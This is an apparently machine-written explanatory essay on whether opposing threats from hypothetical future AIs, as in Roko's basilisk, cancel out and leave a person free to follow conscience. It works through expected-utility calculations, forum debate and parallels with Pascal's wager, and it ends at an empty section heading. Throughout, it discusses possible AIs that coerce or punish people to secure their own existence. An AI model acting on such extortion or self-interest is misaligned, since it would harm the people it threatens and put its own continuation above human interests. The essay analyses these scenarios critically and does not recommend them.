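# Whether Opposing Threats from Possible Future AIs Cancel Out and Leave an Agent Free to Follow Its Conscience

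## Threats from possible future AIs and the reply of following one's conscience

Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment from 2010 about a future artificial intelligence that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to create it. A few people have found it frightening. One reply is that even if such an AI is possible, so are others that would punish exactly the people who helped the first one. If the opposing threats weigh the same, they cancel out. Nobody can then lower their risk by obeying either side, so a person may as well follow their conscience. Whether this reply holds is a question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. There is a similar, older reply to Pascal's wager in the philosophy of religion.

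### Roko's post and its reception

In July 2010, Roko, a contributor to LessWrong, posted about a benevolent future AI. LessWrong is a community blog founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI and decision theory. The AI would pursue what Yudkowsky called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they had thought further and grown wiser. According to the LessWrong article on the episode, Roko reasoned that such an AI would do so much good that it would want to exist as early as possible. It might therefore have committed itself in advance to punishing anyone who knew about the risks to human survival but gave less than all of their disposable income to reducing them. People who expected punishment would give more money, and the AI would arrive sooner. Roko added that people who had thought about the argument would be the most likely targets, because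 they could better model the AI's reasoning.

Rob Bensinger (2015), in *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, pointed out that Roko took the argument as a reason never to build an AI of that kind. Popular retellings usually present it as a pitch for donations, but Bensinger noted that the websites that described it this way never cited anyone who had used it to raise funds. When a commenter remarked that such threats would sooner bring a mob with pitchforks to the gates of Yudkowsky's research institute than bring in money, Roko answered that he was on the side of the mob.

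Yudkowsky called Roko an idiot, deleted the post and banned the topic from the site for several years. He later explained that he had not believed the argument. He was angry that someone who thought he had found a harmful idea would publish it, and he feared that somebody might repair the argument. Roko had reported that one person at the institute was already having nightmares. The ban made the story famous, and according to RationalWiki's article *Roko's basilisk*, Yudkowsky later called the removal "a huge mistake". It is still disputed how seriously he took the danger at the time. In the discussion under Bensinger's article, one reader guessed that Yudkowsky thought there was perhaps a 10 percent chance of a working version of the basilisk. Bensinger said he would be very surprised if Yudkowsky gave even a 5 percent chance to a realistic quick fix.

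Most other users rejected the argument, mainly because an AI, once it exists, gains nothing by punishing people for what they did earlier. Yudkowsky extended this objection in 2014, writing that the best outcome for a blackmailing AI is for people to believe in the punishment and comply, after which it can avoid using resources to punish anyone. To be sure that the AI would carry out the punishment anyway, a person would need very detailed knowledge of how it reasons, which Yudkowsky thought nobody on Earth had.

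The idea outlived its original form because it did not depend on the AI being benevolent. Yudkowsky considered the benevolence a red herring and had worried from the start about the whole family of variants. A later forum post, *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, asks whether there are arguments that a large class of future superintelligences would all predictably consider. Such restatements assume that an AI needs no concern for humanity to have a motive. An AI with almost any goal can pursue it better if it exists, so it might want people to help create it. This version is harder to dismiss by saying that a good AI would never behave so badly, and Roko's remedy of not building one particular design no longer covers it. But it also replaces one AI with many whose goals differ, which is necessary for their threats to cancel out.

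### Newcomb's problem and acausal threats

Unlike an ordinary blackmailer, the AI in these stories sends no message, and it does not exist when its victim has to choose. Such a threat is called acausal. It works only if the victim infers that some agent would make it and if that agent predicts the victim's reasoning. The forum question *Is acausal extortion possible?* treats it as the hostile counterpart of acausal trade, in which two agents each simulate the other to predict what it will do.

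The case for taking this seriously depends on the idea of expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Under all the decision theories relevant here, an agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, but the theories differ in which probabilities they use to calculate it.

Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960, illustrates the disagreement. A predictor who is right 99 times in 100 sets out two boxes, and a player may take the closed box alone or both. The open box holds £1,000. The closed box holds £1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the player to take both. The predictor has already filled the boxes. Under *causal decision theory*, only the effects of the choice count, and the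 choice cannot change what is in the closed box. If *q* is the probability that the million is there, taking the closed box alone is worth *q* × £1,000,000 and taking both is worth £1,000 more, so taking both is better whatever *q* is. *Timeless decision theory*, which Yudkowsky proposed, and its successor *functional decision theory* take into account that the predictor worked out how the player reasons, so the player's way of deciding settles both the prediction and the choice. On that view, taking only the closed box is worth 0.99 × £1,000,000, or £990,000, and taking both is worth 0.01 × £1,000,000 + £1,000, or £11,000.

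A story on LessWrong applies the same disagreement to threats. Alice lives first, and Bob is a later program that will do things she likes if she left him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice knows his source code exactly. If Bob follows causal decision theory, the threat is empty. By his time the money is either there or not, so punishing Alice would leave him worse off and change nothing, and Alice can see in his code that he will not do it. Suppose instead that Bob follows timeless decision theory. He can then reason that Alice, by modelling him accurately, is in effect running a copy of him in her head. That copy shows her now what he is disposed to do later. A disposition to punish might therefore benefit him, even though each act of punishment is a pure loss.

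Alice acts before any punishment, so her choice can influence Bob's through ordinary cause and effect. If she were convinced that Bob would punish her for not paying, causal decision theory would give her a good reason to pay. The unusual theory is needed only to explain why Bob would follow through. A person therefore does not get rid of the worry merely by following causal decision theory themselves. They would need to be confident that every AI that might threaten them follows it too, or has some other reason not to carry out the threat.

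A human being also knows far less than Alice, who has Bob's source code, and can only guess about a mind that nobody has built. Nor has anyone shown formally that the theories in the timeless family give in to blackmail. An agent that can bind itself to carry out a threat can presumably also bind itself to ignore one, though that is a different reply from cancellation and needs its own treatment. These are reasons to think the probability of punishment is very low. The cancellation reply, if it works at all, works even if that probability is above zero.

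### The conscience policy

"Follow your conscience" needs a definition before anyone can test it. Take an agent choosing between options, say helping to build a certain AI and declining to help. For any option *a*, let V(*a*) stand for how good the option is by the agent's own values when all threats from possible AIs are left out of account. Let T(*a*) stand for the expected harm from threats: for each possible AI, take the probability that it comes to exist and punishes someone for *a*, multiply by the amount of harm, and add up over all the AIs. The expected utility of the option is then

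EU(*a*) = V(*a*) − T(*a*),

with both quantities finite and on the same scale. The *conscience policy* is to choose the option with the highest V and pay no attention to T. The *lean* between two options *a* and *b* is the difference T(*a*) − T(*b*), and *cancellation* is the condition in which T is the same for every option, so that every lean is zero. Under cancellation, ranking the options by V alone gives the same order as ranking them by V − T.

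The definition of V excludes threatened harm to other people as well as to oneself, because many people's consciences weigh consequences. Suppose a woman's deepest conviction is that she should prevent as much suffering as she can, and an AI would harm a great many strangers unless she helped it. If her conscience counts that harm, it may well tell her to obey, and the larger the threat, the more firmly it will do so. "Follow your conscience" would then be the same advice as "give in to the biggest threat", and the argument would have no separate course of action to support.

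The conscience policy sets aside only the harm an AI would inflict as a penalty for the option the woman took. If she thinks a certain system would be dangerous to everybody, whether or not she meets its demands, that danger counts in V like any other consequence of building it. The policy also does not require her to defy an AI's demands. She may decide to work on an AI because she expects it to cure diseases, and so do what some possible AI would demand without having considered its threats.

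A conscience that ignores real harm to strangers is arguably a poor one, which is a fair objection to her policy as a general rule of life. The objection doesn't apply where the threats cancel out, because the expected harm she ignores would have been the same whatever she did. Where they don't cancel out, the lean toward one side measures how much expected harm her policy overlooks, and she would need some further reason to accept it.

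### The argument in numbered premises

People discussing the basilisk often raise the possibility of opposing threats from other AIs, usually by asking why anyone should fear an AI that punishes people for not helping but not one that punishes them for helping. No early version of the argument that appeals to conscience or one's own values has been found, and similar arguments reach different conclusions. One commenter under Bensinger's article imagined rival AIs bidding for human support. One would add a reward to the punishment, another would ask for only a cent in return, and the winner would offer only rewards. Under this argument, people should back the most generous bidder, which is not the same as following their conscience. Another reader objected that the AIs could promise anything and keep none of their promises. In his angry 2010 comment, Yudkowsky did write about cancelling, but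 he meant that a friendly AI could undo the effects of giving in to blackmail, so blackmailers would gain nothing by trying.

The following version is therefore a reconstruction.

1. Many different AIs might come to exist, and more than one of them might punish people for what they did beforehand.
2. The demands of these AIs conflict: for any conduct that some of them would punish, others would punish the opposite.
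3. The conflicting threats balance, so that the expected harm from threats is the same for every option the agent has.
4. If the expected harm from threats is the same for every option, threats give the agent no reason to prefer one option to another.
5. So the agent's own values, with threats left out of account, should decide.

Premise 1 assumes very little, and anyone who worries about the basilisk is poorly placed to deny it. Premise 4 follows from the definition of expected utility, for an agent who can put a probability on each threat. The argument therefore depends mainly on the step from conflict to balance. A reply to *Is acausal extortion possible?* points out that under modal realism, the view that all possible worlds are real, for every combination of condition and consequence some god somewhere asserts it. That would establish premise 2 but not premise 3, because we cannot infer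 from the existence of every threat what share of the worlds contains each one. Two threats can make exactly opposite demands and still differ in how likely they are or how much harm they carry.

### Two meanings of escape

If all the premises hold, the agent has escaped the threats in the sense that they no longer affect the choice, and the agent is free to act on other grounds. But the agent may still be in danger, because cancellation makes T equal across the options without making it small. If one AI would punish helping and another would punish declining, with the same probability and the same harm, the agent faces that risk either way.

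Yudkowsky points out that an AI has little to gain from following through on a threat, which lowers T for every option. If T fell to zero, the agent would be both safe and free to choose, whereas cancellation alone would leave it free to choose but not safe.

The difference matters because frightened people tend to ask about safety. *Is acausal extortion possible?* mainly asks whether being aware of such scenarios makes a terrible outcome more likely. A balance between the threats that bear on one's future conduct does not answer that question, because a person cannot choose to forget the idea. An answer would have to come from the considerations that bear on T itself, namely what an AI could gain by punishing anybody and how much a human can know about the reasoning of a machine that does not exist yet.

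## Two AIs with exactly opposite demands

The cancellation reply is most likely to work when only two AIs matter and each would punish exactly what the other demands. If AI A would punish anyone who does not do some act X, and AI B would punish anyone who does, no option is safe.

### Interstice's rival AIs

The LessWrong user interstice described a case of this kind to the person who had asked the forum about acausal extortion. An AI that wants to exist might punish people who did not help create it. But there might be two such AIs, A and B, that hate each other, and B might punish people for having helped A. B's threat is a *counter-threat*, meaning a threat by one possible AI to punish those who obey another. In this case X is helping A.

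The questioner answered that any such AI would presumably want people to bring it into existence. Interstice asked which AI that was. Each one wants itself to exist, and making one more likely makes another less likely, so their shared motive can still lead to conflicting demands. Interstice also compared giving in to paying danegeld, the tribute English kings used to buy off Viking raiders. Giving in to the most aggressive extorter gives the others a reason to start making threats too.

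The questioner later restated the argument in *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, crediting it to interstice. In this version, there are not two AIs but so many competing for influence over the same humans that nobody could make an informed decision to obey any one of them, especially since the others would have an incentive to commit to punishing anyone who obeyed it. The questioner was not convinced and suspected that AIs capable of competing this way would cooperate instead.

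### The calculation

Take a programmer who is deciding whether to help build A. Let pA be the probability that A comes to exist and punishes her for not helping, and let hA be the amount of harm it would do to her. Let pB and hB be the corresponding figures for B, which would punish her for helping. Doing X exposes her to B, and not doing X exposes her to A, so

EU(X) = V(X) − pB × hB

EU(not-X) = V(not-X) − pA × hA

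Subtracting the first line from the second gives

EU(not-X) − EU(X) = [V(not-X) − V(X)] − [pA × hA − pB × hB]

The first bracket is the difference between the options by her own values, and the second is the lean. If pA × hA equals pB × hB, the lean is zero and the options differ only by her own values. This can happen even if the two AIs aren't equally likely. For example, B could be a tenth as likely as A and still balance it by threatening ten times as much harm.

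If both probabilities are 0.001 and both harms are 10,000, on the same scale as the programmer's own values, the expected harm is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10 whichever option she takes. If her conscience favours not-X by 3, we can set V(X) = 0 and V(not-X) = 3. X then scores 0 − 10 = −10, and not-X scores 3 − 10 = −7. She should decline to help, because declining is better by 3, the same margin as if she had never heard of either AI.

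Without B, X scores 0 and not-X still scores −7, so she does better by obeying A. Adding B leaves A's threat in place and makes obeying A as dangerous as defying it. She can then follow her conscience, but her best available score drops from 0 to −7.

She still faces one chance in a thousand of a harm of 10,000, whichever option she chooses. If both harms doubled, the expected harm from the AIs would rise from 10 to 20 either way, so X would score −20 and not-X −17. Not-X, the option her conscience favors, would still be better by 3. Adding more pairs of perfectly opposed AIs would likewise make both options worse without changing which one is better.

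A demands help in order to become more likely, so her choice affects the probabilities. This means that pA is the probability of A's punishment given that she declines, and pB is the probability of B's punishment given that she helps. Each option slightly reduces the threat attached to it, because helping A makes its rival B less likely and declining makes A less likely. If the two reductions are the same size, the threats still balance, and interstice thought that one person's influence on such things was probably negligible anyway. The balance also doesn't depend on whether A and B could both exist, because expected harms add up in the same way even if the arrival of one AI would rule out the other.

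### More AIs and more options

With many possible AIs, the threats still cancel only if the total expected harm T is the same for every option, but they do not have to come in matching pairs. For example, one AI that adds 10 to the expected harm of declining is balanced by two that each add 5 to the expected harm of helping.

Some threats do not affect a decision because they apply whatever the person does next. One answer in the forum thread made fun of the basilisk by listing four imaginary entities. The first punishes people who tried to prevent its existence, and the second punishes people who did not try to prevent the first. The third punishes anyone who wasted time thinking about such things, and the fourth rewards them for it with free ice cream. A reward counts as negative harm in the sum. The programmer has already done the thinking, so the third and fourth entities each add the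 same amount to both of her options and do not affect whether she should help build A.

Extra options further complicate the cancellation argument. Most people who worry about the basilisk would prefer not to get involved with any of these AIs. Suppose the programmer can help A, help B or help neither, and each threat still adds 10 to the expected harm of any option it punishes. The total for each option then depends on exactly what the two AIs demand.

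| What the AIs punish | Help A | Help B | Help neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| A punishes anyone who does not help A; B punishes anyone who helps A | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Each AI punishes anyone who does not help it | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Each AI punishes only those who help its rival | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The threats cancel only in the top row, which is interstice's original case. In the middle row the AIs' demands mirror each other, but a programmer who helps neither is exposed to both threats. If her conscience favours helping neither by 3, that option scores 3 − 20 = −17, against −10 for helping either AI. In the bottom row, helping neither is both what her conscience favours and the only safe choice.

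The argument therefore needs some AIs that would punish people for helping and leave alone those who declined. Pointing to AIs that want opposite things isn't enough. Two rival AIs may both want to exist, and if each punishes people for failing to help it, both will punish a person who helps neither.

The reasoning so far shows what follows if the expected harms are equal, but not that they are equal. Someone might think they are for at least three reasons. The possible AIs might really be symmetrical, people might know too little to favour either side, or there might be so many possible agents that no single one matters much. Contributors to the thread often conflated these claims, but they fail for different reasons.

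### Symmetry among the AIs themselves

Someone who has examined a coin and found its two sides alike has good reason to give heads and tails the same probability. The corresponding claim about AIs is that for every possible AI that would punish not-X, another would punish X, with the same expected harm. If that were true, cancellation would be a fact about the world, and a much better informed person would reach the same conclusion.

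Establishing it would require a way of swapping the AIs that also swaps the options. Two equally capable research groups might, for example, be building AIs that differ only in name, each of which would punish anyone who did not help it. Swapping the AIs turns "help A" into "help B", so those two options must carry the same expected harm. But the swap leaves "help neither" unchanged, so the programmer can't infer from it how dangerous that option is compared with the others. This is why the middle row of the table contains a 20 even though it is symmetrical between the AIs.

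For a choice between helping and declining, the symmetry would have to match AIs that punish people for declining with AIs that punish people for helping. Rivalry gives some AIs a motive to punish helpers, but it doesn't make them as common, as likely to carry out the punishment or as harsh as the AIs that punish people for declining. Interstice claimed only that some possible AIs might have directly opposed values, which is a much weaker claim than full symmetry. The questioner doubted that an AI's exact opposite would be as likely as the AI itself.

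### Ignorance of what the AIs would want

Interstice relied more on ignorance, and thought that something stranger than any of these scenarios would probably happen and that nobody knows what future extorters would want from us. The traditional rule for such situations is the *principle of indifference*, which is to give possibilities equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour one over another. Someone who has never seen a certain coin may still call heads and tails equally likely, even though the coin could be bent. Similarly, the programmer may give A and B a probability of 0.001 each because she cannot tell which is more likely, without believing that the AIs are symmetrical. She should then accept that one may turn out to be more likely than the other.

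Interstice also concluded that an AI has nothing to gain by threatening people who can't work out what it would want them to do. That would reduce both pA and pB, and so make the programmer safer.

The questioner used a comparison with chess to argue that our ignorance has limits. Nobody can predict the exact moves of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any human, but we can predict that it will give up a pawn rather than a queen, other things being equal. Interstice replied that people have a good theory of chess and much experience with it, but have neither for acausal bargaining. A superintelligence might also have gone through several conceptual revolutions that humans know nothing about. The questioner answered that the prediction about the queen requires only the rules of chess, which are simple.

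The questioner needs something to play the part of those rules, and the proposed candidate is that an AI will want to exist. That is plausible, and from it we can infer something about what A might demand, but much less about how many other AIs would punish people for obeying A, or how severely. Still, the principle of indifference applies only when there is no reason to favour either side, so even a weak reason rules it out.

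Another contributor argued that the calculation is hopeless because two imaginary gods with almost identical stories may give opposite orders, and nobody can obey both or tell which is more likely to be real. The questioner thought this argument would also rule out utilitarianism, since utilitarians can't calculate all the consequences of an action either and make do with approximations. That is a fair answer to the claim that nobody can reason about such things at all. But an approximation is useful only if its errors are smaller than the quantity it estimates, and here a small error could change which threat seems to outweigh the other.

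The principle of indifference also has a well-known weakness, in that its results depend on how one lists the possibilities. Suppose the programmer is sure that the total probability of a punishing AI is 0.002. If she lists two possibilities, A and B, each gets 0.001 and the threats cancel. But she might equally well divide the AIs that would punish her for declining into two kinds, those that care only about their own existence and those that believe they would benefit humanity. The 0.002 is then split equally among three possibilities, and in two of them the AI punishes not-X. The expected harm of not-X rises to about 13.3, and that of X falls to about 6.7. Not-X now scores about −10.3 and X about −6.7, so she ought to obey A. If she had instead divided the AIs on the other side, the calculation would have favoured following her conscience. In either case, she has learned nothing new about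 AI. She might decide not to assign exact probabilities, but then she can no longer say that the expected harms are equal.

### Dilution among countless possible agents

Two answers in the thread tried to avoid the question of which side is more likely by arguing that, with so many possible agents, any particular one carries negligible weight.

One of them compared the case to Pascal's wager, the argument for believing in God because there is so much to gain if he exists. The comparison concerned a merely possible AI that nobody ever builds. There are too many such entities, responding in different ways to different behaviour, for anyone to let a single one guide their conduct. Whatever importance they have must be divided among all of them, so each gets very little. A person who managed to consider them all should make the same decisions as before.

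The other answer was quantitative. Its author argued that anyone who wants to bargain acausally with something has to bargain with everything they can conceive of, because they have no information about what is really out there. He or she took 10¹⁰⁰ as a modest figure for the number of hypotheses on each side, and suggested that 10 to the power of 10²⁰ was more realistic. The expected gain is then so small that it is not worth even an attojoule of thought, a billionth of a billionth of a joule. On this view, worrying about one particular AI would be an extreme case of privileging the hypothesis, a fallacy that the essay *Privileging the Hypothesis* illustrates with a dispute about quantum mechanics. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, had admitted that no concrete evidence favoured single-world theories, but thought that such evidence might still turn up and that the origin of quantum probabilities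 was still an open question. The essay replies that there must be a trillion better ways to answer that question.

Tiny weights for individual agents can add up to a total that isn't tiny. Suppose a million slightly different AIs replaced A in the running example, each with a probability of 0.000000001 and all demanding X. Each would add only 0.00001 to the expected harm of declining, but together they would add 10, the same as A did. If the programmer dismissed them one at a time, she would ignore a threat as large as A's.

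Dilution works better when the AIs make different demands. Suppose the expected harm of 10 comes from 1,000 equally weighted AIs, each demanding a different act, and nobody can perform more than one of these acts. If the programmer obeys one AI, her expected harm falls from 10 to 9.99. That is a lean of 0.01 towards obeying, which is trivial beside the 3 by which her conscience favours declining. One contributor described this sort of situation as a person being mugged by imaginary gods from every direction at once. Dilution supports the conscience policy here even though the threats have no exact opposites. The threats don't strictly cancel, because a small lean remains, and it would matter if the harms were large enough.

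The answer with the 10¹⁰⁰ hypotheses goes further by counting possible victims as well as possible AIs. The AI doesn't know anything about the programmer either, and would have to pick her out from all the beings it could imagine. Suppose there are 10¹⁰⁰ equally likely AIs, and whichever one exists picks one victim at random from 10¹⁰⁰ possible beings and does 10,000 units of harm. Each possible AI then adds 10⁻¹⁹⁶ to her expected harm, and all of them together add 10⁻⁹⁶. If those assumptions were right, she would be safe and free to choose even if the threats didn't cancel.

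The questioner objected to the assumption that all possible agents are equally likely. A future AI would share a universe, and even a planet, with the people who worry about it. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* uses the same point against the comparison with Pascal. The AI could originate on Earth within a few decades of someone's thinking about it and have ordinary causal connections to that person. This seems right, and it is a serious problem for dilution. If A has a probability of 0.001, no number of remote possibilities with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ will make it less likely.

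The person who gave the numerical answer replied that an AI in our own universe is causally linked to us, so the threat is not truly acausal. That may be the correct use of the term, but it doesn't give the programmer an answer about the AIs that people might actually build. The comparison with Pascal's wager had the same limit from the start. The person who made it accepted that it no longer applies once somebody expects the AI to be built, and then recommended defiance for a different reason, which is that it makes blackmail less likely to work.

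The questioner and another contributor gave very different estimates of the likelihood, and neither had much to base a number on. The questioner found such probabilities very hard to estimate, but thought that responding to the basilisk would almost certainly change the chance of something terrible by more than 1 in 1,000, and perhaps by more than 1 in 100. The other contributor's best guess was 1 in 10 billion, because a series of unlikely things would have to happen, including that no other powerful agent with a better use for the resources stepped in. For a harm of 10,000, a difference of 1 in 1,000 gives a lean of 10, which is more than enough to outweigh the programmer's conscience, while a difference of 1 in 10 billion gives a lean of 0.000001.

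Even if the questioner is right that possible agents differ greatly in probability, it doesn't follow that the programmer should obey A. B would also come from this planet, from the same period and probably from much the same kind of research. Whatever makes A a realistic possibility may do the same for B, in which case she still has to ask whether the two balance. The questioner thought they would not. On this view, a god who punishes belief is as plausible as one who punishes unbelief, but an AI has practical reasons to want to be built, so an AI with the opposite wish is much less likely.

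## Pascal's wager and the many gods objection

The best-known objection to Pascal's wager, the *many gods objection*, is that other possible gods might reward or punish different conduct. A god who punishes belief may well be as plausible as one who punishes unbelief, but philosophers of religion have argued about this since the eighteenth century without agreeing. The objection has the same form as the cancellation reply, and its defenders and critics have already tried most of the arguments available to either side.

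### Pascal's table

Blaise Pascal, a seventeenth-century French mathematician, left the wager among his notes for an unfinished book, the *Pensées*. He argued that someone who cannot tell whether God exists should still believe, or at least take steps towards believing, because it is the best bet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* puts his main argument in a table, where ∞ is the infinite value of salvation and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are any finite values.

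| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, and f₁, f₂ and f₃ are finite, wagering for God is worth ∞ × *p* + f₁ × (1 − *p*), which is infinite whenever *p* is positive. Wagering against God is worth f₂ × *p* + f₃ × (1 − *p*), which is finite. Anyone who gives God's existence a positive probability should therefore wager for him.

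Pascal began by giving God's existence a probability of 1/2, apparently because he thought reason could not settle the question. This relies on the principle of indifference, which gives different probabilities depending on how the possibilities are divided. But Pascal's argument doesn't need the 1/2, because with an infinite reward a probability of one in a billion would work just as well.

### Gods who want different things

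The French philosopher Denis Diderot remarked that an imam could reason in the same way. J. L. Mackie later added that the one true church might be that of the Anabaptists, the Mormons, or the worshippers of Kali or Odin. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, James Cargile showed in 1966 how easily one can invent more gods. For every real number *x*, there might be a god who prefers contemplating *x* to doing anything else.

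Adding more gods doesn't help the unbeliever if each god rewards only its own followers. Craig Duncan's table in *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal’s Wager* has one god who saves only Christians and another who saves only Muslims. Christianity and Islam both have infinite expected utility, so the wager gives no reason to prefer one to the other, but unbelief still has only finite expected utility. The unbeliever is in the same position as the programmer who helps neither AI when each would punish anyone who did not help it. Adding a god who saves everybody would give unbelief infinite expected utility too, but a defender of the wager can answer that this god would also save believers, who have the further chance of being saved by their own god.

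The unbeliever needs a god who treats believers worse than unbelievers. In an article published by Internet Infidels, a secular website, Michael Martin described a "Perverse Master" who inflicts infinite punishment on anyone who believes in God or any other supernatural being. According to Elizabeth Jackson and Andrew Rogers in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober suggested in *Betting against Pascal's Wager* (1994) that undiscovered laws of nature, rather than a god, might give atheists eternal pleasure after death and believers eternal pain.

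If the stakes are finite, a god who rewards believers and a Perverse Master who punishes them can offset each other, as the two AIs did. Suppose each has a 0.001 probability of existing, the god would give believers 10,000 units of good, the Perverse Master would do them 10,000 units of harm, and both would leave unbelievers alone. Believing then has an expected value of 10 − 10 = 0, the same as not believing. If the Perverse Master were only half as likely, the expected value of believing would be 10 − 5 = 5, so believing would be better.

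### Infinities that do not cancel

With infinite stakes, the expected payoffs from the two gods no longer add up to 0. Believing is now worth ∞ × 0.001 − ∞ × 0.001, or ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. If it equaled some number *c*, then *c* + 1 would have to equal *c*, because ∞ + 1 is the same as ∞. Making the Perverse Master half as likely changes nothing, since half of ∞ is still ∞. So we can't say that the gods balance or that either outweighs the other.

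Jackson and Rogers apply this to a choice between Christianity, Islam and atheism. If each religion promises infinite happiness to its followers and infinite misery to everyone else, and Mougin and Sober's laws of nature reward atheists and punish everyone else in the same way, then all three options have a mixture of ∞ and −∞ as payoffs, and expected utility gives no reason to choose any of them.

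Infinite threats would also undermine the cancellation reply. Suppose AIs A and B each threatened the programmer with infinite harm. Helping A would score 0 − ∞ and declining would score 3 − ∞, and both are −∞. The difference between them would be undefined instead of zero, and the 3 units by which her conscience favours declining would disappear from the calculation. Jackson and Rogers hold that finite consequences should count only when the infinite ones balance. That would let her conscience decide, but the rule would first need an explanation of what it means for two infinities to balance.

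Pascal's wager has a problem even with only one possible god, if his reward is infinite. Alan Hájek (2003), in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager*, imagined a person who tosses a coin and wagers for God only if it lands heads. Half of ∞ is ∞, so tossing the coin has the same expected utility as wagering for God outright. The same is true of wagering for God only if a die lands on six, or only if a lottery ticket wins. Almost anything a person does, including going for a beer to avoid thinking about the question, leaves some chance of ending up a believer. All these actions therefore have infinite expected utility, and Pascal's premises, even if true, don't favour wagering for God over any of them.

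Bradley Monton replied that a person whose coin lands tails is back where she started and has the same reason to toss it again. If she keeps tossing, she will eventually get heads with probability 1. Another critic pointed out that this depends on the chance of success not shrinking too fast from one try to the next. If she rolls a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then one with 16, and so on through the square numbers, and wagers for God when a particular side comes up, the probability that she ever wagers for God is only 1/2.

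Hájek concluded from this result that either decision theory or this simple treatment of infinite utilities must be wrong, since the result would make all practical reasoning useless. The same problem arises with infinite threats. If the programmer faced an infinite penalty from A for declining to help, any attempt to help would still carry some chance of failure, so every option would have an expected utility of −∞. A's threat would then give her no reason to obey, even if B were impossible. But she would have no good reason to ignore A either, because the arithmetic would simply have broken down.

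### Making the probabilities matter again

If infinite rewards make every positive probability equally good, then even the slightest chance that a Perverse Master or a god who favours unbelievers exists is enough to block the wager. Duncan calls this the ambitious version of the many gods objection, and he rejects it. He imagines two lotteries, each decided by drawing a marble from an urn with one white marble and 999,999 black ones. Any black marble wins the first lottery, but only the white one wins the second. The first is plainly the better gift if the prize is a million dollars, and it is surely still better if the prize is infinite happiness.

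There are several ways to get this answer. George Schlesinger proposed an extra rule, which is to choose the option most likely to bring the infinite reward when the expected utilities are all infinite. Duncan prefers to replace ∞ with a finite number H, as large as one likes. Let *p*c be the probability of a god who saves only Christians, *p*s the probability of one who saves only sceptics, and *f* the expected worldly advantage of not believing. Subtracting the expected utility of unbelief from that of Christianity gives H × (*p*c − *p*s) − *f*, so Christianity is the better bet exactly when

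*p*c − *p*s > *f* / H.

If *f* is 3 and H is 10,000, Christianity is the better bet if its god is more likely than the sceptics' god by more than 0.0003. If H is 10 billion, a difference of more than 0.0000000003 is enough. A rival god therefore defeats the wager only if it is at least about as probable as the Christian god.

Jackson and Rogers keep the eternal afterlife but assume that nobody can feel more than a finite amount of happiness or misery at any one moment. They calculate each option's expected value over longer and longer periods and find the ratio that the totals approach. In their example, an imaginary man called Peter is choosing among eight worldviews and gives atheism a probability of 0.5 and Islam only 0.03. Over 100 years, atheism has a much higher expected value than the others. Over 100 trillion years, the best choice is Buddhism, which in this simplified example promises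 an afterlife of exactly that length. As the period grows without limit, Islam becomes the best choice, because the penalty for rejecting it is severe and no other worldview with an exclusive and eternal heaven is more probable. Tossing a coin to decide whether to convert is worth less than converting, so Hájek's difficulty disappears.

Jackson and Rogers accept that Christianity is no longer automatically the best choice, and that someone who thought Mougin and Sober's laws of nature likely enough should remain an atheist. To the objection that there are infinitely many possible worldviews, they reply that every decision table leaves out some possibilities. This is true, but the omissions are harmless only if they are too small to change the ranking. In the long run, Islam scores 1.5 per year for Peter, and the next best options, Mormonism and Hinduism, each score 1.2. Suppose he moved 1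 percent of his credence from atheism to a new god who gave Mormons 10 units of happiness a year forever and everyone else 20 units of misery. Mormonism would gain 0.1 and Islam would lose 0.2, so they would tie at 1.3. Whether the many gods objection succeeds therefore depends on how good the particular probabilities are.

### Are some gods more probable than others?

Defenders of the wager often answer that Cargile's gods are silly. Jeff Jordan dismissed such inventions because they have "no backing of tradition", and James Franklin argued that the worldly Parisians Pascal was addressing in 1660 took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka replied that they knew about Judaism, Islam, paganism and many kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined others. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God* also rejects the excuse that Pascal didn't know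 about other cultures. Tradition is some evidence of what people have believed, and perhaps weak evidence of what is true, but a lack of followers can't reduce a god's probability to zero.

Another response is to believe in some god and hope it is the right one. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* answer that an infinite reward could come from a machine that makes everyone supremely happy whatever they believe, and that there could be a Perverse Master who punishes everyone who believes in a god.

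In 1989, William Lycan and Schlesinger gave a more theoretical argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises. When several scientific theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists prefer the simplest. The idea of an absolutely perfect being is simple, and the other qualities that believers traditionally attribute to God follow from it. The hypothesis of a god who loves one particular number raises questions, such as why that number, and answering them makes the hypothesis more complicated and less probable.

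This is a good argument against Cargile's gods, but it less clearly favours a god who rewards belief. Duncan argues that a morally perfect being would not deny people salvation because of innocent beliefs, any more than a fair teacher would give sweets to everyone in the class except a child with red hair. If he is right, a god's perfection is a reason to doubt that it would make salvation depend on belief, as the wager requires.

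Duncan does not think the sceptics' god is morally perfect either, since that god also excludes people for innocent beliefs. But if the evidence for God is insufficient, as the wager assumes, people who withhold belief are at least respecting the evidence, and a god who rewards them rewards a kind of virtue. Duncan weighs this advantage against the scriptural support for the Christian god, which he considers extremely weak. He finds both gods so improbable that he thinks nobody can say which is slightly more likely.

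Many Christians would reject his estimate of the evidence. Even if he is right, he has shown only that we can't tell which probability is higher, not that they are equal. When H is enormous, a difference too small for anyone to detect would be enough to determine which choice is better.

### Bartha's stable beliefs

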